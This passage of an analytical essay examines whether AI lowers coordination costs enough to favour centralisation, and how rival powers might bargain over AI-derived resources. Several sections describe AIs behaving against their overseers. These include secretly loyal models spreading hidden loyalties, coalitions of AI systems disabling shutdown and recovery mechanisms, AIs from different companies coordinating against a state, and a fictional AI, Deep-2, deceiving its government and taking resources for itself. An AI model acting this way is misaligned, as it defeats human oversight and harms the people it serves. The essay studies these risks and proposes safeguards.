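Cutting coordination costs by 99% makes an organization's best size only ten times larger. The limit on size disappears if the coordination cost per worker stops rising with headcount, even if some cost remains. Dai's conclusion that one AGI could efficiently run everything therefore depends on whether that cost still rises with headcount when every worker wants the same thing.

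### Local knowledge

The AI researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's argument compelling for AGIs that reliably serve a particular person, but replied that some difficulties of coordination don't come from conflicting aims. In Shah's experience of large companies, the main difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complicated for anyone to understand easily. Dai answered with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. A merged company could let each division run like a separate firm and step in only on the rare occasions when coordination would help, so it would do no worse than the separate firms. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete with other firms, so the company would have less evidence of which ones worked well. Dai thought separate accounts would largely solve this, because the company could still close a division that lost money.

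In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek made a broader case against central control, arguing that no planner could run an economy efficiently because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Much of it is about particular times and places, such as which truck is about to travel half empty, and is out of date before anyone can report it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, examine whether advanced AI overturns this argument. They model a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Each manager chooses how much effort to put into work that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The parties later divide the proceeds by the Shapley value. Managers who own their cafés could earn something without headquarters, so they have more reason to make the effort. If headquarters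 owns both cafés, it can run them under a single plan.

Let λ be the factor by which joint planning multiplies the return on a manager's effort. Let α be the fraction of the ordinary return that the manager could still get without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, for example, central ownership is better whenever joint planning raises the return by more than 60%. But if only the manager can have the local knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning the ovens, and local ownership is better, as Hayek concluded. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this conclusion by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. Sales records can reveal a neighbourhood's tastes, and a model can learn an expert's habits from recordings of their work.

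Headquarters must also be able to use what it learns. With *N* similar managers and a headquarters that can process information from only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) · (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, the condition guarantees that central ownership is better when λ exceeds about 4.8 if headquarters can keep track of 25 cafés, or 1.2 if it can keep track of them all. Central ownership may still be better below these thresholds.

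Local ownership is valuable in the model because it motivates managers who have interests of their own. The model leaves out AI managers that share headquarters' goal, which need no such motivation. Including them would strengthen Dai's case. If local knowledge can also be shared freely, the remaining reasons for local control are mostly delays, errors and limits on what one system can process.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in retailing. In the 1980s, head office at Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% now. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also tended to grow larger. But the trend began long before modern AI and has other causes, such as investors buying up small businesses,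 so it is a weak guide to how far AI will increase centralisation.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that could keep decisions local. AI may handle rare situations badly because it has little data about them. A rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Competition and privacy laws can block large combinations of companies or data, and people may insist on human judges. They expect the technical limits to matter less as AI improves, but the legal limits depend on politics.

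### What teams of AI agents cost to run

Experiments with teams of language models help separate the losses Dai describes from those Shah describes. The agents in a team usually work on the same task and have no reason to deceive each other, so any losses come from communication and error.

These losses can be large. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure, giving each the same computing budget. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams lose information because their members have to compress what they know into messages, while a single agent can see everything it has done so far.

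Team structure also affected how mistakes spread. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, compared with 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could already do more than 45% of a task. As models improve, one powerful agent could therefore become a better choice than many cooperating ones, though these patterns explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

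*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises and then falls as a team of agents grows. The amount of text the agents process grows with the square of their number. In logic and abstract algebra, the accuracy of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, fell by 27.45% as the team grew from one agent to eight. Additional agents can also contribute little new information. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. For some teams, that number has an upper limit, no matter how many agents join.

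Better organisation reduces this overhead. If 100 agents all message each other, they need 4,950 two-way channels, but if each communicates only with a coordinator, they need 100. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that structured coordination limits the overhead as teams grow. The coordinator may then become the bottleneck, like a headquarters that can keep track of only 25 cafés.

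The essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* rejects comparing groups of AIs to teams of people. Humans need markets and contracts because they can't share the contents of their minds, whereas one AI could pass a skill to another by copying parameters. On this view, economists should ask why AIs would stay separate enough to trade. Readers objected that two copies that have learned different things may no longer be compatible, and that a model can attend to only a limited amount of material at once. Copies given different jobs would then become specialists that have to communicate.

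The experiments support Shah's claim that coordination still takes effort when agents share aims. They don't refute Dai's weaker claim that organisations would grow, since even a partial reduction in that effort raises the best size for an organisation. Most of the tests used small teams and models that are now outdated, so they can't show where the new limit on size would be.

### Competition between countries

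Dai's fifth step doesn't follow from efficiency alone. Shah pointed out that a country with an inefficient economy doesn't go bankrupt and disappear, so nothing like natural selection forces countries to centralise. Their governments would have to understand Dai's argument and trust it enough to act. Dai replied that countries also compete for military strength, diplomatic influence and prestige, and that those that fall behind will have less influence over the future even if they survive. Dai also warned that such predictions can be wrong, since many people in the West once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets.

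Competition can spread a way of life that few people would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land could feed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Yet countries can also persist for a long time with policies that put them at a disadvantage. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and could give them more energy. A country could similarly accept slower growth to avoid putting its economy under one AI, as long as its rivals did not gain enough to overpower it.

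The size of the lead therefore matters. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leading country or company could make a temporary advantage permanent by seizing untapped sources of power. The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all the others. If several countries accelerated together, perhaps none would gain such an advantage.

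### Three groups and an irreversible merger

A group can also gain power by joining with another. Suppose three groups, A, B and C, hold 40, 35 and 25 units of power, and any coalition with a majority can take all 100. No group has a majority alone but any two do, so C is as useful a partner as A, even though it is weaker.

If A and B form an ordinary alliance and agree to divide everything 55 to 45, C can offer B an even split. B gains 5 by changing sides, and C gets 50 instead of nothing. A can then offer C 60 and keep 40 for itself, and B can respond with a better offer. Some pair can always do better by replacing the current deal, so the core is empty. This instability gives some protection to the group outside the alliance, because it can still bid for a partner.

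A merger that nobody can undo removes that protection. Once A and B have merged, one agent controls 75 units. C can't win B's people over with a better offer, because they no longer have 35 units to bring to a new alliance. The first coalition to merge wins permanently, so each group has a reason to accept poor terms quickly rather than risk being left out.

The strongest group may even be at a disadvantage. The table shows what happens if the partners share the 100 units in proportion to the power they bring.

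| First merger | What the partners get | Shut out |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 53, B 47 | C |
| A and C | A 62, C 38 | B |
| B and C | B 58, C 42 | A |

B and C each do best by merging with the other, which leaves A with nothing. In practice, the groups whose AIs can most easily verify each other might merge first instead, perhaps because the same company built both AIs. A group that insists on being able to correct its AI might find no partner willing to merge.

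The example assumes that a majority takes everything, and the result changes if defence is easier than attack. If a coalition needs 80 units to defeat the rest, no pair can do it and C is safe. If it needs 70, A and B are the only pair that can. Neither could win with a different partner, so C loses even without a merger.

Fighting also destroys resources. If defeating C would destroy 20 of the 100 units, a merged A and B could expect only 80 from a war. Under Nash's rule, they would settle with C and split the 20 units saved, so C would get 10. C would have more time to make a counteroffer if the merger took long to verify. The three groups could also agree that no two of them may merge without the third, but they would have to detect a secret merger before it was complete.

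A binding treaty could shut C out just as firmly as a merger, because C's problem is the coalition's permanence. Assadi suggests that future technology may help rivals prove facts about their strength without revealing secrets, and perhaps detect lies. If it also let them make promises they couldn't break, A and B could make their alliance permanent while keeping separate goals.

### Would AIs need laws?

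People who control no powerful AI could be in C's position, or worse. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Robin Hanson argues that such people could still live well if AIs obey the law. He compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees can live on what they own as long as their neighbours respect their property, even if those neighbours don't share their values or want their skills.

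It is important that AIs use the same law among themselves as they use with people. An AI that took a retiree's savings would then be breaking a rule that protects its own property from other AIs. People would not have to police the AIs, because the AIs would have their own reasons to keep the system working. Hanson also thinks this approach is more practical than controlling what AIs want. *Chalmers Reply #2* responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who would ideally like proof that AIs, and every system they create, will always have benign values. Hanson considers this far harder than enforcing contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, and he notes many successful precedents for such contracts.

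In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that AIs that can merge will have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. A company doesn't need courts to stop one of its machines from stealing from another, and a merged agent wouldn't need them for its parts. If Dai is right, preserving today's legal institutions would do little to protect people. Respecting human property would limit the merged agent without benefiting it, unless its goal gave weight to people.

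Another possible problem for Hanson is that AIs could keep laws among themselves without extending them to people, even if they never merged. In the late nineteenth century, European powers kept the peace among themselves fairly well while dividing up most of Africa, but the rules they followed with each other did not protect the Africans whose land they took.

Dai's argument is weaker while many AIs remain separate. They would still need a way to settle disputes, and working within an existing legal system usually takes fewer resources than fighting, even for the strong. Coordination between AIs will also probably improve gradually, so people may notice power becoming concentrated in time to respond. Hanson's case is therefore strong for a period like the present, when AIs can't reliably verify a merger, but weakest for the retirement he describes, when AIs are vastly more capable than people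 and have had time to solve that problem.

Secure property might not be enough either. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models agents that each spend fixed shares of their money on their own products and on other agents' products. Money spent on others' products may not come back, leaving the buyer less to spend later. With two agents, buying from the other is worthwhile in the long run only if it provides at least twice as much utility per dollar as making the product oneself. With more agents, in some equilibria the weaker ones buy nothing from the most powerful and get no benefit from them. The model fits Hanson's retirees poorly because they plan to spend their savings, but people who needed an income from trading with AIs could have this problem.

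One reader of Hanson's post objected that any law protecting people must also prevent the centralisation of power. This requirement applies within each group as well as between groups.

### Who the AIs obey

Dai sees it as a disadvantage when workers don't fully share their leader's aims, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats the same disagreement as a safeguard. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, go on strike or reveal what they know. In 1973, President Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. A leader whose AIs can do all this work no longer needs people's consent.

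The scale could be enormous. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, by 2030, the largest AI company could afford to run between 1 million and 10 billion AIs at once if each were as efficient as a human brain. They describe three ways in which a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state:

| Danger | How it could lead to a coup | Some proposed checks |
|---|---|---|
| AIs openly loyal to one leader | They replace people who might refuse an illegal order | Train AIs to follow the law, and divide control of military AIs between several officials |
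| AIs secretly loyal to one person | Each generation builds the same loyalty into the next, until the military adopts one | Audit models, have several people review code, and use AIs from several developers |
| A few people with exclusive access to the best AI | They outmatch everyone else at strategy, hacking and weapons design | Share capabilities with other institutions, and give outsiders oversight |

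A leader may not need to plan a coup from the start. In one of the scenarios, a government rushes to deploy robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots later carry out some illegal orders. Secret loyalties would be harder to notice. Davidson and colleagues cite an exercise in which auditors with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team without that access missed it.

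The danger extends beyond soldiers to large companies. Shah was less worried about these companies than about governments that their people can no longer control, since competition law already limits companies. Dai doubted that the law would keep limiting them, because governments restrict large companies partly for being inefficient, and AI would remove that reason. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that companies with concentrated wealth can lobby more effectively, and that companies whose AIs select and summarise the news gain influence over public debate.

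Mergers could make the problem worse because a leader who controls a group's AIs can commit all its power at once, while a democratic group may need months to ratify an agreement. The need for ratification can help a group hold out for better terms, but this helps little in the three-group example, where the first two groups to merge take everything. Groups with unaccountable leaders could form the winning coalition before the others can ratify an agreement.

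Safeguards can preserve most of the efficiency that Dai describes. AIs that carry out every lawful instruction and refuse unlawful ones would still avoid nearly all the time and money lost to office politics and monitoring. Some checks would reduce efficiency more, such as requiring several people to approve each change to a model. Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader could remove many of their proposed checks. But they argue that some, such as the terms on which a company supplies AI to a government, can be changed only if more than one party agrees, and that others would stop people who would seize power only if it were easy.

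*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, since powerful capabilities are harder to monitor when many people have them. Safety depends on whether people can challenge decisions and hold someone accountable for them.

Buying AIs from several developers also protects a state less than it seems to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. If AIs from different companies can coordinate, a state that uses models from all three might still find them acting together against it.

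*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) gives a stricter test, under which dividing power helps only if no coalition can block every means of recovery. Suppose a state has three ways to regain control of its AIs, and three AI systems, X, Y and Z, help to run them. X or Y can disable the courts' access to the AIs, Y or Z can disable the backup military network, and X or Z can disable the emergency shutdown. No system can block all three alone, so the design looks safe against any single failure, but any two systems can block all three by working together. A manual shutdown that involves no AI would defeat all these coalitions unless the people guarding it joined them.

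## Power-sharing deals between rival states

A state that expects AI to make one country dominant can try to build the strongest AI first or agree with its rival to share what AI makes possible. The two states could own one AI together, or keep separate AIs and divide future resources by a fixed rule.

The choice between sharing an AI and building one alone motivated Critch and Russell's theorem about principals with different beliefs. If two nations can't agree on what a jointly owned AI should do, each may prefer to build its own. A joint AI that isn't Pareto optimal, perhaps because it ignores a bet both nations want, could also lead one of them to build alone. If they build separately, they may race to develop ever more powerful military AI, which leaves each of them less time to make its system safe. Critch and Russell think everyone loses such a race, so they want researchers to start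 designing AI that suits joint ownership.

But a Pareto optimal AI can still be worse for one nation than racing. To find out which deals each nation would accept, we need to know how well it expects to do by racing.

### What a race is worth

In March 2026, Forethought published a simple model of two great powers, such as the United States and China. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units of resources, while the other keeps 1 unit. Let *p* be the first power's chance of winning. Each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so it values every tenfold increase equally. The race then gives the first power an expected utility of

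*p* · log(10,000) + (1 − *p*) · log(1) = 4*p*

and gives the second 4(1 − *p*). The first power would be equally happy with a guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units. If the chances are even, that is only 100 units, whereas an even split would give each power 5,000. Each would even accept a deal that gave it just over 1% of the total.

The logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.7, so the first power prefers an even split to the race when 4*p* is below 3.7, or *p* is below about 92%. The same holds for the second power, so both accept an even split only when *p* is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range they can still make a deal, but the stronger power will insist on more than half.

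In the table, the gain is what remains of the 10,000 units after each power receives the least it would accept. The last column shows how Nash's rule would divide the total.

| First power's chance | Least it accepts | Least the second accepts | Gain | Split under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 50–50 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 88–12 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 94–6 |
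| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 98–2 |

### Why waiting is costly

The gain from a deal is largest when nobody knows who would win, and both powers should expect it to shrink as they learn more. Suppose the first power has a 90% chance of winning, and news due next year will, with equal probability, either make its victory certain or lower its chance to 80%. The gain would be zero in the first case and about 8,400 in the second, for an average of 4,200, compared with 6,016 today. Forethought proves that the expected gain falls whatever the current odds, provided both powers share the same estimate and revise it rationally.

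The leader may still want to wait. If the powers always share the gain equally, the leader would get 6,989 units from a deal today. After the news it would get either 10,000 or 5,789, a gamble it values as much as a guaranteed 7,608. Waiting would leave the weaker power with a gamble worth only 65 units instead of a guaranteed 3,011. The weaker power can therefore offer the leader 7,700 units now and keep 2,300, which leaves both better off than if they waited.

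### Risk, odds and trust

These results depend heavily on how much each power dislikes risk. If utility were proportional to resources, an even chance of 10,000 units would be worth 5,000, so neither power would gain anything from an even split. With square-root utility, as in the earlier fuel example, the gamble is worth 2,550 units, and both powers accept an even split only if each has between about a 30% and a 70% chance of winning. The gain from splitting also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the winner got 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000, an even gamble would be worth 3,000 units to a power with logarithmic utility, instead of 100.

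A logarithmic utility function is a reasonable guess for a population that mostly wants to be safe and prosperous, since 5,000 units of resources might provide that almost as well as 10,000. It is a worse guess for a ruler who wants to dominate the rival. If one power's utility is proportional to resources and the other's is logarithmic, Nash's rule gives the first power about 86% of the total at even odds.

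The model also leaves out the danger that worried Critch and Russell, which is that a rushed race could produce an AI that neither power controls. Suppose the chance of this is 20%, that it would leave each power with 1 unit, and that the powers are otherwise equally likely to win. The race is then worth only 40 units to each power under logarithmic utility. Even if neither power dislikes risk, so that utility is proportional to resources, the race is worth only 4,000 units, and both would gain from an even split if building AI under a deal were safe.

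Disagreement about the odds of winning is another obstacle. With logarithmic utility, two powers that each expect to win with 90% probability could still agree on a deal. If each puts its chances at 95%, however, each demands at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no division can satisfy both. With square-root utility, no deal is possible if both put their own chances above about 70%. A merged agent whose weights shift with the evidence can settle some disagreements, but it can't settle this one, because nobody finds out who would have won a race that was called off. A government also has little reason to give up half of the resources unless it believes somebody is likely to gain a decisive advantage.

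Each side also has to trust the other to keep the deal. Suppose the odds are even, and a power thinks its rival might break an even split and take everything. With logarithmic utility, it should still sign unless it puts the chance of betrayal above about 46%. With square-root utility, the limit is 29%. So a deal can be worth making even if it might collapse. But a power about to gain a decisive advantage has an enormous incentive to cheat and would have little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation, so the powers need some other way to enforce the deal.

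### Three ways to keep a deal

Rival states could maintain a balance of power. Each state keeps its own AIs, both grow at an agreed rate, and each watches for violations and retaliates against small ones. Suppose each year of cooperation is worth 1 to a state, and each later year counts for 95% as much as the one before. All future cooperation is then worth 19, so the state won't give it up for a single gain of 10. This works only if each state can observe the other's strength and no single violation is decisive.

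During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and inspectors to verify limits on nuclear weapons. They also limited missile defences, so that each remained vulnerable to the other and had less to gain from attacking. Two powers with advanced AI might similarly leave each other a way to disable their systems. But a better algorithm running in an existing data centre is much harder to spot than a missile silo, and a single such algorithm could upset the balance.

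Rival states could make retaliation more certain by handing it to AI. Forethought suggests systems that retaliate in proportion to each violation, or even damage their own side if that side breaks the deal. Each state would then have to verify the other's retaliation system as well as its other AIs. A system that can commit to punishing violations could also use that ability for extortion.

A second design is to build an AI that enforces the treaty. It would control a force strong enough to punish either power, but each power would keep its own goal and resources. In the past, whoever captured such a force could have dominated everyone else, so rivals had good reason not to create one. Forethought hopes that a jointly designed AI could resist tampering and be easy to verify, though current inspection methods fall far short of that. An enforcer has a narrower task than a merged agent, since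 a rule like "neither side may control more than half" is much easier to write down than a compromise between everything two states want.

The most ambitious option is a single AI that controls the resources of both powers and pursues a joint goal. If both powers have logarithmic utility, each one's share of the resources equals its share of the total weight, so weights of 88 and 12 would produce the 88–12 split in the table. Neither power would have to guard its share against the other, and the AI could use each resource wherever it did the most good by the agreed standard. But states also disagree about how to govern people. A fixed division would allow two political systems to continue, and people who disliked one might be able to move to the other. Forethought counts such diversity as a major benefit of sharing power, and a single AI might not preserve it.

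| Design | What each power must check | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Balance with monitoring | How strong the other's AIs are | The race resumes, unless one side has already won in secret |
| Treaty enforcer | What the enforcer will punish, and that the other side doesn't control it | A force stronger than either power enforces the wrong terms |
| Joint goal | What the AI will do with everything, including in situations nobody foresaw | Neither power has the means to stop it |

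States could also move towards a merger gradually. Several European countries merged their trade policies and later their currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. Goldstein and Salib proposed in 2025 that rival powers jointly develop the most advanced AI, which would give each a stake in the project without requiring them to agree on one goal for everything. With the inspection methods of late 2026, two rivals could sensibly rely on only one of the three designs, a monitored balance, although a sudden technical lead could destroy it.

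### A bargain in fiction

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a short story by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. In it, three AIs bargain over the resources of space. Elara-3 serves the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2, which a Chinese company developed, have their own goals. The three agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of the resources and the other two 25% each, and they design Consensus-1 to enforce the treaty. Consensus-1 keeps their goals separate instead of pursuing a compromise between them.

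Elara-3 accepts only a quarter, even though its side would probably win a war. It is averse to risk, like the people it represents, and it cares about the people a war would kill. The other two care little about Earth, so they leave it to Elara-3.

Bargaining theory can explain why the stronger side would accept the smaller share. Suppose two sides value resources in proportion to their share, with the whole worth 1 to each. The stronger side would win a war with a probability of 70%, but the deaths would lower its utility by 0.5, while the weaker side is indifferent to them. War is then worth 0.2 to the stronger side and 0.3 to the weaker one. Nash's rule gives each side what war is worth to it plus half of the remaining 0.5, so the stronger side gets 0.45 and the weaker side gets 0.55. The same reasoning would apply to human governments if one cared much more about casualties than the other.

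The story's percentages are only illustrative, but it raises a problem that Forethought's model leaves out. A state gains nothing from a generous share if the AI that negotiated it is working for itself. In the story, Deep-2 tells the Chinese government about a public arms control treaty but not about the division of space, and keeps its half of space for its own purposes.

### Deciding too early

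States that make a deal early do so while people know little about what they are giving up, which Forethought regards as the main objection. People may later realise that they reasoned poorly even given what they knew at the time, rather than simply losing a fair bet. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A government could make a similar mistake with the resources of space, perhaps on the advice of an AI it didn't fully understand, and bind generations who had no say.

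Forethought suggests several safeguards. A deal could cover only part of the resources, or let a future AI that the parties agree on cancel it if the terms were clearly unwise when signed. It could also expire. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

A temporary deal is worth less than a permanent one because the powers may renegotiate when the odds are clearer. Suppose the odds of winning a race are even now, but one power will have a 90% chance by the time they renegotiate. Under Nash's rule, each power has an even chance of ending up with 88% or 12%. With logarithmic utility, that prospect is worth about 3,200 units, compared with 5,000 for a permanent even split and 100 for racing now. A temporary deal therefore keeps much of the benefit, provided the powers don't spend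 the intervening years racing for a stronger position. That risk is serious, but I would not count lock-in as an argument against having any deal, since the winner of a race could lock in its own terms without anyone's consent.

### Countries outside the deal

Forethought's basic case for early deals is that both parties gain and nobody else is hurt. The second claim is doubtful when two parties divide all future resources, because other countries may have claims to some of them. The United States and China, for example, together contain only about a fifth of the world's people.

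Forethought also compares early deals to choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance, an idea it traces to Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. People who don't know what position they will hold have a reason to choose terms that suit everybody. But only the contenders face this uncertainty. A country that already knows it can't win the race has almost no bargaining power. Even with a 2% chance of winning and the same logarithmic utility, it would accept 1.2 of the 10,000 units.

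Smaller countries might still prefer a deal to a race that leaves one power in control, because they could play two powers off against each other, but a joint AI would remove that option. The two powers could easily give the rest of the world more. If they reserved half of everything for other countries and took 2,500 units each, each would still have 25 times what the race is worth to it at even odds. However, in the model they have no reason to do this, so other countries would have to demand a place in the negotiations before the two powers settled their terms.

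### Agreeing not to build

Some people would reject all three designs and have states agree not to build AI powerful enough to give anyone a decisive advantage. This looks unattractive under Forethought's numbers, in which the 10 units each power controls today have a utility of 1, a race at even odds has a utility of 2, and an even split has a utility of 3.7.

But those figures assume that somebody stays in control of the AI. Suppose we count human extinction as equivalent to having a thousandth of a unit, which gives a utility of −3. A ban is then better than a race if the race has more than a 20% chance of causing extinction, and better than a joint project with an equal split if the project's chance is above 40%. These thresholds depend on the value we give to extinction, and a logarithm provides no finite value for having nothing.

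A ban has two other advantages. Inspectors would need to look for large training runs, which is hard, but they wouldn't need to work out an AI's goals. And if both powers stop, the odds stay unclear, so they can take time to negotiate without losing the gain from a deal. But a ban also needs protection against secret projects, and every country that could build such an AI would have to join.

### Talks between the United States and China

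By late 2026, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. During President Donald Trump's visit to China in May, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first session took place during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents but kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

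Trump and President Xi Jinping approved a channel for such alerts later in September, along with further dialogue by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

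The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, doesn't mention a military agreement and reports only that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control.

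None of this comes close to sharing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls continued. In the week of the meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in making such chips itself. In Forethought's model, a power that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 90% can demand almost 4,000 units instead of 100. A government may therefore want to extend its lead before it bargains, even though doing so reduces the total gain from a deal.

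Sharing test methods and reporting incidents could give each side some of the information it would need to monitor a balance. The military agreement that Bessent described would make the other enforcement methods harder to use. If no major military operation may begin without a human decision, neither power can hand retaliation entirely to an AI, and a treaty enforcer can't command its own army. The two governments would have to either exempt the enforcer or put people in charge of it, and if they chose the second, each would have to trust those people not to take sides.
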